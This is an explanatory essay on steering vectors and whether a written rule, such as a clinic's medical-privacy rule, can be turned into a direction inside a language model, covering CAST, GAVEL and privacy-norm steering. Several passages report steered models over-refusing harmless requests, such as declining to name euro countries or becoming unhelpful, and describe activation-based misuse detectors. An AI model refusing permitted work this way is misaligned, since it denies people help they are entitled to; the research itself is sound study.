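# Linking written rules to directions inside language models

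## Activations, directions and steering vectors

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a developer adds to a language model's internal state, while the model runs, to change what it writes. Researchers have built these vectors to make models more or less flattering, more or less likely to refuse a request, or more inclined to talk about weddings. The model needs no retraining, and the change disappears when the developer stops adding the vector.

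Most instructions to language models are sentences. A clinic that runs a chatbot might put this one at the top of every conversation: "Do not reveal a person's medical information unless that person has consented." Such a sentence is a written rule. This one forbids an act and makes an exception. It is an open question whether anyone can convert such a rule faithfully into a steering vector, or into some related change inside the model, so that the model follows the rule without having it in its input.

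### From text to activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) describes the steps. A tokeniser splits the input text into tokens and gives each one a number from a fixed vocabulary, so "cat" might become 1777. A lookup table turns that number into a long list of numbers, called the token's embedding, and the model adds information about the token's position. The list then passes through a stack of layers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It picks one token, such as "sleeps", appends it to the text and repeats the process.

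The way the layers connect matters for steering. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as taking its input from a running total, called the residual stream, and adding its result back. At any depth, the residual stream is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far, and whatever one layer has added stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Parts of each layer, called attention heads, also copy information from one token's stream to another's, so the numbers at the word "diagnosis" can come to reflect whose diagnosis the conversation is about.

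An activation is the list of numbers that a model holds at one layer for one token. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, each activation has 768 numbers; in large models, each has tens of thousands. You can picture an activation as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and the step from one point to another as a vector, an arrow with a direction and a length. Because each layer works by adding to the residual stream, a person can add a vector to it too, and the remaining layers then run on the changed activation.

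### The linear representation hypothesis

Adding a vector to an activation is useful only if the vector's direction means something. The linear representation hypothesis holds that many properties of a text, such as its sentiment or its language, correspond to directions in activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives one simple formal version, which treats an activation as a sum, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept present. How far an activation extends along a concept's direction would then measure how strongly the concept is present.

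The idea that language models represent features as directions is a hypothesis with several versions of different strength. The strong form holds that models represent all features this way, and the weak form that they represent some this way. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect counterexamples to the strong form, including days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. They regard the weak form as nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in question. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the linear representation hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family".

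In one study in the survey, researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello and looked for a direction in its activations that separated black stones from white. A linear test got 62 to 75 per cent right. When they tested instead for "my stone" against "your stone", accuracy rose to 99 per cent. The activations encoded the board linearly, but by player rather than by colour. This matters for written rules because their writers pick categories that suit people, and a model may organise the same material differently.

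Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity only makes sense if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the set of inputs. By that standard, a direction for refusal in one model is no evidence that the same model, let alone another, has a direction for "this person has consented". Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Weights to Activations* that steering needs only approximate linear structure, stable enough for adding a vector to have predictable effects, rather than the full hypothesis.

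### Making a vector and adding it

The commonest recipe is the difference of means. A researcher collects texts that have a property and texts that lack it, runs the model on both, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (mean activation with the property) − (mean activation without it)

To steer, they multiply v by a number α, the strength, and add it to the activation h as the model generates text:

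h′ = h + αv

Suppose each activation has only three numbers and the property is "the reply withholds a diagnosis". Two replies that withhold the diagnosis have activations (3, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 2), with mean (4, 1, 1). Two replies that disclose it have activations (1, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 0), with mean (1, 2, 1). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives v = (3, −1, 0). The third number is zero because both groups have the same average there, so steering with v won't change that number.

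Now take a fresh activation, h = (2, 2, 4). Multiplying it by v entry by entry and summing, an operation called the dot product, gives 3×2 − 1×2 + 0×4 = 4. The mean of the withholding replies scores 11 on the same test and the mean of the disclosing replies scores 1, so h sits nearer to disclosure. Adding the vector moves it:

| Strength α | Steered activation h′ | Dot product with v |
|---|---|---|
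| −1 | (−1, 3, 4) | −6 |
| 0 | (2, 2, 4) | 4 |
| 0.5 | (3.5, 1.5, 4) | 9 |
| 1 | (5, 1, 4) | 14 |

A negative strength pushes towards disclosure. A strength of 1 moves this activation past the average activation for withholding replies, where the examples are a less useful guide.

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) gives a good reason to use means. Given pairs of activations, one with a property and one without, it proves that adding the mean of the differences to the activations without the property brings them closer to their partners, in average squared error, than adding any other single vector. With pairs, the mean of the differences equals the difference of means. The guarantee covers only the average, and only moving activations without the property towards those with it. When Im and Li steered towards refusal on questions where the unsteered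 model already favoured the refusing answer, the probability of that answer fell by about 34 percentage points, because the vector moved activations that were already where they should be.

Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, regardless of their lengths. It is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so doubling either vector doesn't change it. For v = (3, −1, 0) and w = (3, 0, 1), the dot product is 9 and each length is √10, so the cosine is 9/10 = 0.9, a close match. The cosine of v with (1, 3, 0) is 0, which means the two are unrelated, and with (−3, 1, 0) it is −1, which means they point in exactly opposite directions.

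Cosine similarity is harder to interpret in real activation spaces. With 1,000 dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine within 0.1 of zero, so a value near zero is not evidence that two directions are unusually distinct. A low cosine also doesn't prove that two vectors have different effects. Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from seven styles of prompt and found that they pointed in different directions but performed about equally well.

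### Early history

The method grew out of a narrower experiment by Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022). In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, they took the smallest GPT-2, chose a target sentence, and adjusted a random vector by gradient descent until adding it to the model's activations made the model produce that sentence. Vectors added in the middle layers recovered sentences almost perfectly, while vectors added at the embedding or just before the output mostly failed. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition, which needs no optimisation. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first, and added the result to the activations for an unrelated prompt. A vector from one pair of prompts is noisy, so Panickssery, Gabrieli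 and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs. Each pair was one multiple-choice question ending in two different answer letters, so that subtracting would cancel everything except the choice. Later papers often cite this work as Rimsky and colleagues (2024), and most of them start from its method.

### Layer, position and strength

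The formula leaves three things open, and the text of a rule settles none of them.

The first is the layer. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and found the largest effects at layer 13 and its neighbours. In the 13-billion version, the best layer was usually 14 or 15. Activations began to separate by behaviour about a third of the way up, and for refusal they did so quite suddenly at layer 10. Middle layers tend to work best in other studies too, with exceptions. Turner and colleagues found that a vector for weddings worked best at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL's 48 layers, where it brought wedding words into more than 90 per cent of completions, against about 2 per cent without steering. There is no settled explanation for why middle layers tend to work best. Lee and colleagues point out that the theorems that predict linear structure concern the final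 layer.

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) warn in *TopoSteer* that steering at the wrong layer can be worse than not steering at all. They propose choosing the layer based on the spread of the individual differences that go into the mean. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) avoids the choice by steering at every layer, using a small trained component to set the strength based on the current activation.

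Position means which tokens receive the vector. Panickssery and colleagues added it at every token after the user's prompt. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes lighter schedules that add the vector only at the last input token, only over the first few positions, or with a strength that fades as the reply grows. The choice could matter for a rule about disclosure, since a model may name a diagnosis in its first sentence or its tenth.

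Choosing the strength causes the most trouble. In the worked example, the steering vector v has a length of about 3.2 and the activation h has a length of about 4.9, so a strength of 1 adds a vector 65 per cent as long as the activation. At a layer whose activations were ten times as long, the same vector would be only 6.5 per cent as long as the activation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore expresses strength as a fraction of the current activation's length, so that a given value produces the same relative change in every layer and model. Even then, the best value depends on the layer. In *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering models to answer in a chosen language, a strength of 1 was enough at early layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the best value around layer 20 was 5. Strong steering at early layers made the output incoherent.

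*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the choice of α as still largely heuristic. It suggests first finding the largest strength before the output degenerates, for instance into a few repeated tokens or text that no longer depends on the prompt. The second step is to choose the value below that maximum that brings out the concept most while keeping a measure of text quality within a set limit.

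Tuning a steering vector requires examples, and the choice of examples affects the result. In *AxBench*, a benchmark of steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) chose the strength for each concept using half of the test instructions and reported scores on the other half. A researcher who tunes and evaluates a vector on the same conversations learns little about how it will behave in new ones.

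### Why compare with a prompt, and why want a direction at all

The obvious alternative to steering with a vector made from a rule is prompt steering, which puts the rule itself in the model's input as text and takes almost no effort to try. Outperforming an unsteered model is a weak result for a vector if prompting would have worked just as well. Prompting is also hard to beat. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, found no activation method that was more effective than prompting without larger side effects.

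A system prompt and a steering vector can sometimes work together. Panickssery and colleagues measured the probability that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat assigned to answers showing a target behaviour. For corrigibility, roughly the willingness to accept correction, the probability was 0.57 with no intervention, 0.79 with a system prompt, 0.83 with the vector and 0.93 with both. But for refusal, it was 0.95 with the prompt alone and 0.92 with both.

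Unlike a written instruction, a steering vector has a strength, α, that a developer can set to any value, with zero switching the vector off. A developer who writes "be very careful with medical information" cannot ask for 30 per cent more care and expect to get it. A vector also takes up no space in the prompt, which matters when an operator has many rules and long conversations. Ostermann and colleagues stress that small changes to a prompt's wording or order can change the model's behaviour. Vectors can be unreliable too, since the same one may help on some inputs and have no effect or do harm on others.

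Directions are interesting most of all because one can inspect them. The dot product in the worked example also works as a detector, because a high score suggests that the property is present. Across 500 concepts in AxBench, difference-of-means detectors ranked a text with the concept above one without it about 94 per cent of the time. A simple count of words reached 91 per cent on the same texts, so much of the detectors' success may come from vocabulary. Ostermann and colleagues also caution that changing a behaviour with a vector does not show that anyone has understood the reasoning behind it.

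Lee and colleagues separate two claims that are often confused. The first is that a linear test can recover a property from the activation. The second is that the model uses that property, so that changing the activation changes the output in the corresponding way. Both must be true for a direction to count as the internal form of a written rule. Because the medical rule is a prohibition with an exception, the steered model would have to behave as it does with the rule in its prompt: keep one patient's diagnosis private, explain diabetes to anyone who asks, and release the record once that patient has agreed. It would have to do so even in conversations unlike any used to make the vector.

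## What a written rule contains and what one direction can express

A model has to do several separate things to follow the clinic's instruction, "Do not reveal a person's medical information unless that person has consented". It has to decide what the words cover, notice when the rule applies, avoid one kind of act, recognise an exception, and know what to do when another instruction conflicts with the rule.

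### The parts of the medical rule

| Part | In the medical rule | A case that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A reply could draw on somebody's medical information | A caller asks why Anna missed work |
| Forbidden act | Revealing that information | The chatbot says it can't discuss Anna's chemotherapy |
| Exception | That person has consented | Anna signed a form naming her brother |
| Priority | Not stated | A paramedic asks about Anna's allergies |
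| Terms to interpret | "Reveal", "medical information", "consented" | Anna consented last year, about a different illness |

The rule covers medical information about a particular person, not medicine as a topic. It doesn't apply to a question about how insulin works, which is medical but concerns nobody in particular. It may apply to "Why was Anna away last week?", which contains no medical word, because the true answer may be a diagnosis.

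A chatbot can also break the rule while declining to answer. If it says it can't discuss Anna's chemotherapy, it has revealed her treatment, so making refusals more likely doesn't prevent this kind of violation.

The exception depends on a fact that may not appear in the request. Two conversations can differ only in one line of the patient's file and still require opposite replies. The word "that" also ties the consent to the person the information is about, so Ben's consent does not permit sharing Anna's record.

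Real privacy rules also allow more exceptions than consent. *Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA)*, a summary of US health-privacy law by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, lists many situations in which a provider may disclose records without the patient's authorisation. They include treatment, payment, public health work, disclosures required by another law, and disclosures to the patients themselves. A provider can also obtain informal permission from circumstances that clearly gave the patient a chance to object. Taken literally, the clinic's rule would stop a chatbot from sending a record to the surgeon who is about to operate without the patient's consent to share it.

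*Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) reports that language models treat words such as "must" as strong evidence of an obligation regardless of context, and are much less likely to judge that an obligation exists when softer words express the same duty. A direction built from sentences with and without "must not" could therefore reflect the phrase more than the duty.

Much of the work on steering has had simpler targets than written rules. These include concepts a text can be about, such as medicine; traits, or general tendencies in behaviour, such as discretion; and styles of expression, such as formality. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) covers 50 behaviours in five categories, none of which consists of rules with exceptions: persona archetypes such as pirates, personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, style and format, and public figures.

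Concepts, traits and styles all come in degrees, which suits steering because its main setting is strength. It is hard to say what it would mean to apply the medical rule one and a half times as strongly. Steering towards medicine would only make the clinic's chatbot talk more about illness. Steering towards discretion comes closer to the rule, since it might stop the chatbot from telling a stranger Anna's diagnosis, but it would also tend to stop the chatbot from telling the brother she named on the form.

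### What the wording leaves open

Splitting the rule into parts doesn't settle how to apply them. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, makes this point using hermeneutics, the study of how people interpret texts. Even a clear principle can leave open which facts of a case are relevant, how broadly to read its terms, and how much weight it carries against other principles. Whoever applies the principle has to make those judgments, because its wording can't settle them in advance.

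The medical rule leaves many cases unclear. Reasonable people who accept it could disagree about whether "she's at her usual Tuesday appointment" reveals medical information, whether a gym's record of someone's weight counts, and whether consent given to a hospital extends to its chatbot.

Language models also disagree about how written rules apply. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which five open models judged whether replies in real conversations complied with each of 56 rules, rewritten from principles on the list that Anthropic uses to guide its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, in more than half of the conversations, the models failed to agree. For the rule about showing a desire solely for humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85 per cent of conversations.

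These figures overstate the problem for a rule like the clinic's, because a single dissenter out of five counted as disagreement and "humanity's benefit" is much vaguer than "medical information". But He and colleagues also found a pattern that would carry over to the clinic's rule. When a broad and a narrow reading of a rule led to opposite verdicts, the models usually applied the broad one, though the strength of this tendency varied by model and rule. Telling the models which reading to use usually made them more consistent.

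Priority is a different problem, because no single rule determines which should prevail when rules conflict. Buyl and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, checked 21 principles against pairs of replies from two datasets that developers use to train models on human preferences. In 15 to 20 per cent of pairs, at least two principles favoured different replies. The human annotators never treated any principle as absolute in these conflicts. When all the applicable principles favoured the same reply, the annotators still chose the other one 28.9 per cent of the time on one dataset and 14.4 per cent on the other. Some of that disagreement may come from errors by GPT-4o, which Buyl and colleagues used to judge which reply each principle favoured.

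A model with the rule in its prompt also has to interpret it, but it can reconsider what "medical information" means in each new case. With a difference-of-means vector, whoever chooses the examples has settled much of the meaning beforehand. If every disclosing example names a diagnosis outright, the examples don't show that hints count. If annotators would split evenly on whether a hint is disclosure, the average blends two different rules.

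### Why a fixed vector seems unable to hold a condition

Suppose the clinic has settled all of these questions and has a perfectly precise rule. There is still an argument that no single steering vector could express it:

1. Ordinary steering adds the same vector, αv, on every input.
2. The medical rule requires different conduct on different inputs. The chatbot should withhold a record in one conversation and release it in another.
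3. The same addition changes conduct in the same way on every input.
4. Therefore, no fixed vector can be the rule.

The claim about ordinary steering is accurate. *IDEEA* (2026) describes standard methods that compute a direction from contrasting examples as using a "single static operator" for all inputs. The claim about the medical rule follows from the rule's exception. The argument is weak where it assumes that the same addition always has the same effect on the model's behavior.

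That assumption can fail even in a very simple model. Suppose the chatbot's inclination to disclose a record is a single number, and it discloses whenever the number is above zero. The number is 1 without consent and 5 with consent. A vector that lowers the number by 3 in both cases gives −2 and 2, so the chatbot now discloses the record only with consent. The vector contains no information about consent, but it works because the number was already lower without consent. If the starting numbers were the other way round, lowering both by the same amount could not produce the right behaviour.

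Real models can express more than this, because their later layers respond nonlinearly to the output of earlier layers. Suppose a unit in a later layer computes max(0, m + n + b − 2), where m is 1 if the reply would reveal medical information, n is 1 if consent is missing, and b is the contribution of the steering vector. Suppose also that a positive result pushes the model to withhold the information.

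| Would reveal information (m) | Consent missing (n) | Output without steering (b = 0) | Output with steering (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Making the same addition in all four cases changes the result only in the case the rule is about. Something like this can happen in practice. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a constant vector that produced some conditional behaviour.

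The argument leaves open the possibility that a fixed vector can produce rule-following, but the model itself has to compute the rule's condition. In the toy example, the unit that combines m and n must already exist, and the vector only pushes it over its threshold. If the model has no such unit, or the vector doesn't reach it, nothing makes the steering selective. The difference of means only compares averages, so calculating it doesn't involve searching for such a unit.

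Plain steering towards refusal often increases refusals of harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) found that refusal vectors had this effect in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. One of their steered models declined to name two countries that use the euro.

### Conditional activation steering

Their remedy is to stop asking one vector to do everything. Conditional activation steering, or CAST, uses a behaviour vector v, which is an ordinary steering vector, and a condition vector c, which serves only to decide whether to add it. This is a form of gated steering, in which a test on the current activation controls the vector. The formula is:

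h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · α · v

The term proj_c h is the projection of the activation h onto c, the part of h that lies along c. The function sim is cosine similarity, and f is 1 if the similarity passes a threshold θ and 0 otherwise.

For example, take the activation h = (2, 2, 4) and the steering vector v = (3, −1, 0) from the earlier calculation, and let c = (0, 0, 1). The projection of h onto c is (0, 0, 4), and its cosine similarity with h is 4 divided by the length of h, about 0.82. With θ = 0.5, the gate opens, and at strength 1 the activation becomes (5, 1, 4). For the activation (4, 1, 1), the similarity is only about 0.24, so the gate stays shut and the activation doesn't change.

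Once the gate opens, CAST adds the behaviour vector at every later step of the reply. The test and the steering can happen at different layers. In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the test for harmful prompts worked best at layer 7, and the gate opened when the similarity was *below* 0.048. An automated search chose the layer, the threshold, and whether the gate opened above or below it.

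Building the vectors takes two sets of contrasting examples. For refusal, Lee, Padhi and colleagues attached typical openings of refusals and of compliant answers to 100 ordinary instructions. For the harmful condition, they used 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts across 45 categories and as many harmless ones. In both cases they took the direction along which the examples varied most, after centring them, instead of a plain difference of means. They then measured refusals on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they hadn't used to build the vectors:

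| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before → after | Harmless prompts refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

This is a large gain in selectivity, and later work supports the basic idea. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) used CAST to reduce toxic text from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. At a given level of toxicity, CAST harmed the model's fluency less than steering without a gate. With a limit on the loss of capability, it cut toxic continuations from 6.52 to 3.70 per cent. *GAPS* also gated the individual numbers in the activation, steering only those that currently looked more like toxic text than non-toxic text. Adding this to CAST lowered the rate to 2.14 per cent.

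CAST can also combine conditions, such as refusing if a prompt contains hate speech *or* asks for a legal opinion. Each condition has its own vector and threshold. Reversing a threshold comparison gives a NOT, so the model can refuse everything except health questions, for example. A model restricted to hate speech prompts refused other prompts more reliably than one restricted to legal opinions, probably because hate speech is less like the other categories.

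The conditions in these experiments are all topics or kinds of harm. One is health consultation, but if a clinic used it to trigger refusals, its chatbot would refuse to explain diabetes. The medical rule needs a condition closer to "this reply would reveal a particular person's information, and that person hasn't agreed". CAST could use such a condition, but only if someone found a direction that detects it. The behaviour vector would also have to change, because a refusal can itself reveal a diagnosis.

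### GAVEL's logical rules

*GAVEL* puts more of a rule's structure into explicit logic. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) first define 23 "cognitive elements", which are small, nameable things a model might be doing or discussing, such as making a threat, telling the user to click something, or talking about tax. For each element, they collect short example texts and ask the model to revise them while thinking about the element. They record the model's activations as it writes and use these to train a small neural network to detect the elements token by token.

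A rule is then a formula over the elements. The one for phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to trick people into handing over information, is:

c₈ ∧ (c₂ ∨ c₆ ∨ c₂₀)

Here ∧ means AND and ∨ means OR. The elements are creating content (c₈), telling someone to click or enter something (c₂), telling someone to provide something (c₆) and personal information (c₂₀). The system keeps a record of which elements have appeared, usually across the whole conversation, and the rule fires once the formula is true. Assuming the detectors work perfectly, four invented requests would come out like this:

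| Request to the model | c₈ | c₂ | c₆ | c₂₀ | Does the rule fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an email from "your bank" asking for a password through a link | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explain which button changes my password | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Write a poem about the sea | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Write a newsletter ending "click here to read more" | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

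The newsletter is harmless, and the formula shows why the rule flags it. This is an advantage over a single vector, whose mistakes can't be traced this way. Translating a rule into logic still takes care. In Rozenfeld and colleagues' plain-English version of the phishing rule, one condition is telling someone to "grant" something, but the formula uses the element for "provide", even though their list has a separate element for granting access.

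GAVEL detected misuse accurately in a test on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The test covered nine kinds of misuse, each with 100 violating conversations and 500 harmless ones on related subjects. GAVEL's average balanced accuracy, the mean of its accuracy on violations and on harmless conversations, was 0.96. A classifier that learned each kind of misuse as a whole from the same sort of activations reached 0.92. CAST's condition test, which Rozenfeld and colleagues used purely as a detector, reached 0.59 and wrongly flagged 60 per cent of harmless conversations. The comparison puts CAST at a disadvantage because it used long dialogues joined into a single string, while CAST's original tests used short prompts.

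Given a description of what to look for, GPT-4 did as well as GAVEL on plain violations. It did far worse when the researchers buried the harmful material in harmless chat. It then caught only 12 per cent of conversations that encouraged delusions, while GAVEL caught more than 85 per cent in every category. However, a language model wrote GAVEL's training examples and most of its test conversations. GAVEL raised false alarms on 8.8 per cent of one set of ordinary conversations from another source, but on almost none of the harmless conversations built for the test.

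GAVEL is mainly a detector. A developer could set a rule to stop the reply, replace it or add a steering vector when the rule fires, but Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only whether the rules fired correctly, not what the model would do next.

In this notation, the medical rule would be "medical information AND a named person AND NOT consent", with NOT expressing the exception. GAVEL's language allows NOT, but none of the nine rules uses it, so nobody has tested an exception. A more serious problem is that the formula doesn't specify whose consent it means. If Anna has consented and Ben hasn't, "consent" has appeared in the conversation, so "NOT consent" is false and the rule doesn't fire when the chatbot reveals Ben's diagnosis. Fixing this would require linking the consent to the person the information is about, which a list of the elements that have appeared can't do.

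### A direction for each part of a privacy norm

The closest experiment to the medical rule comes from *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (Wang, Xiong and Shu, 2026). The paper starts from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In this theory, whether sharing information is acceptable depends on whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as consent. The theory calls these terms the transmission principle. For example, a doctor may discuss a patient's depression with a specialist to plan treatment, but not with friends at a dinner party.

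Wang, Xiong and Shu give separate directions to the recipient, the information type and the transmission principle, because these largely determine whether sharing is acceptable. For each one, they wrote 100 scenarios in five versions that differed only in that respect. In one, somebody asks a coworker about Jordan's health, and the person asking is a specialist, a relative, an employer, a stranger or a journalist. They found the main direction of variation in the activations and added the three directions together:

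h′ = h + α(v_type + v_recipient + v_principle)

Before steering, the researchers checked whether the model represents the parameters separately. A classifier could tell the five versions apart almost perfectly when it used the part of the activation space tuned to the parameter that varied. It got only about 20 per cent right, which is chance, when it used the part tuned to another parameter. In a separate test of whether sharing was appropriate, the single main direction of variation scored 0.43 and three directions scored 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5.

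Wang, Xiong and Shu's results show that the direction of greatest variation was the wrong one for capturing privacy norms. Their data don't quite support their stronger conclusion that no single direction can capture those norms. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples scored up to 0.84 on the same test, and such a classifier also reads the activation along a single direction.

They first tested the steering on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in 200 role-play conversations, half of which made sharing appropriate. Without steering, the model leaked private information in 42.5 per cent of the conversations. A single privacy direction from the linear classifier cut this to 21.5 per cent, and the three directions together cut it to 5 per cent. The paper also gives the last figure as 0.5 per cent in several places, and only 0.5 fits the 98.8 per cent improvement it reports. Either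 figure is well below the 21.5 per cent for the single direction.

It is less clear whether the steered model still shares information when it should. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated 90 per cent of the steered model's replies appropriate, up from 57.5 per cent. But under the only judge prompt in the paper, the assistant should *not* reveal the information, which is the wrong standard for the half of the conversations where it should. The medical rule's exception would show up in that half.

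The same directions also went through two outside privacy benchmarks and a set of 200 everyday instructions that had nothing to do with privacy:

| Steering of Llama 3.1 | Leakage on ConfAIde | Leakage on PrivaCI-Bench | Helpfulness on everyday instructions (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 18.0% | 4.58 |
| One direction, α = 0.5 | 47.4% | 10.0% | 4.13 |
| One direction, α = 1 | 21.9% | 64.7% | 1.07 |
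| Three directions, α = 0.5 | 2.6% | 15.3% | 1.04 |
| Three directions, α = 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.00 |

Judged only by leakage, three directions look much better than one. This may be partly because three directions at the same α add up to a bigger push. That doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because three directions at α = 0.5 damaged helpfulness about as much as one direction at α = 1, but resulted in much less leakage on both benchmarks. All three seem to be necessary, since steering along any one of them alone at α = 0.5 raised leakage on ConfAIde to between 53 and 63 per cent. The benefit didn't extend to every model. In Llama 2, three directions at α = 1 raised leakage on ConfAIde from 23.7 to 43.3 per cent.

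The last column measures helpfulness, and 1 is the lowest possible score, so a model that leaks nothing at α = 1 is also useless for everyday requests. Wang, Xiong and Shu suggest using a lower strength, but its helpfulness had already fallen to 1.04 at α = 0.5, the lowest they tried. Of the steered settings in the table, only the single direction at α = 0.5 left the model usable, and it nearly doubled leakage on one benchmark and nearly halved it on the other.

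The formula suggests a likely reason. It adds three fixed vectors, and their sum is also fixed, so the structure of the privacy norm is used to build the vector but is lost by the time the model runs. Nothing checks whether a conversation involves private information, so the same vector is added whether a user asks for a soup recipe or for Anna's diagnosis.

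## Methods for turning a written instruction into a direction

Wang, Xiong and Shu needed hundreds of purpose-written scenarios to find three privacy directions. A clinic with forty rules would want a quicker method, ideally one that takes a typed rule and returns a vector. Several methods now come close to that, but they use the text in very different ways, which affects how much of the rule the vector can capture. Researchers can put the rule in the model's prompt and record what changes inside the model, give it as a brief to whoever writes the training examples, use it as a search term, or feed it to a second network that produces the vector.

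### Running the model with and without the instruction

The most direct method is to run the model twice, once with the instruction in its prompt and once without, and take the difference in its activations. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, paired requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with the same requests plus an instruction to answer in the data format JSON. They averaged the differences at the last token of each input over many requests, so that the effects of individual topics would cancel out and the effect of the JSON instruction would remain. They then scaled the result to a length of 1 to get a direction, u.

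For format instructions, a formula sets the strength separately for each activation h:

c = z̄ − h·u

Here z̄ is the average dot product with u among activations that had the instruction. If that average is 6, the method adds 4u to a new activation whose dot product with u is 2, and nothing to one whose dot product is already 6. This guards against the overshooting that Im and Li found.

The test prompts came from IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in lowercase. With no instruction in the prompt, four small open models met the format constraints about 10 per cent of the time by chance, for instance by writing a sentence without commas. Steering with the vectors raised this to about 30 per cent. Putting the instruction in the prompt raised it to 60 to 90 per cent, so steering recovered well under half of the instruction's effect. Using both gave a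 noticeable further gain in two of the four models.

Some of the loss comes from averaging over prompts. One constraint was to end the reply with a particular sentence, which differed from prompt to prompt. The average may have kept the general idea of a set ending, but it couldn't keep any one sentence. Specific numbers are lost too. Stolfo and colleagues thought it impractical to make a vector for every possible length, so they made one from instructions like "The answer should be brief" and varied its strength. Raising the strength from 0 to 40 shortened one movie plot from 324 words to 23. At a strength of 20, the vector also made a model more likely to respect a limit of one to five sentences, but the limit was still in the prompt.

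The most informative failure involved instructions not to use a word. The researchers found that the forbidden word was among the tokens these vectors favoured most, so adding the vector made the word *more* likely. An instruction to avoid a word has to mention it, and the mention apparently affected the activation more than the "not" did. The researchers instead built a vector for including the word, from only 20 examples, and subtracted it. This enforced some instructions that the model had ignored as text. For example, the model was asked about the steps for documenting something in SAP, a business program, and told not to say "step". It wrote "By following these steps" without steering and "By following this comprehensive guide" with it.

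This is a concern when converting any prohibition into a direction. The medical rule names what it forbids, so the difference between prompts with and without the rule could point partly towards medical information. The equivalent remedy would be to build a vector for "reveal this person's medical information" and subtract it. Subtracting gives the right sign but omits the exception "unless that person has consented", which the rest of the model would have to supply.

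*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) automates the writing of contrasting prompts. Given a trait's name and a short description, a language model writes opposing system prompts (be sycophantic, don't be sycophantic), questions likely to bring out the trait, and a scoring guide for a judge. The target model answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, and the judge removes answers that don't match their prompts. The vector is the difference between the target model's mean activations on the two remaining sets of answers.

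This is close to typing in a description and getting a vector, but another model expands the description first. If the description were the medical rule, that model's questions would determine what counts as revealing something, and the vector would reflect the exception only if some of them were about patients who had consented.

In both methods, the researcher also chooses which text the model reads and which token's activation to record. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, varied only this choice. They steered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to mention everyday things such as cats or coffee, to adopt a style, to refuse, or to talk nonsense. A reply counted as a success if it showed the target behavior and was still readable.

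| Text the model read | Success using the last token | Success using the average of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

Vectors made from the answers alone were the worst, even though the answers were full of the target behaviour. Ye and colleagues conclude that the useful signal is in the activation just before the model produces the behaviour, not in the activation afterwards. A test with 16 simple word tasks, such as giving the opposite of "big", supports this. Each of these tasks is complete once the answer appears, and vectors taken before the answer steered the model far better than vectors taken from text that included it.

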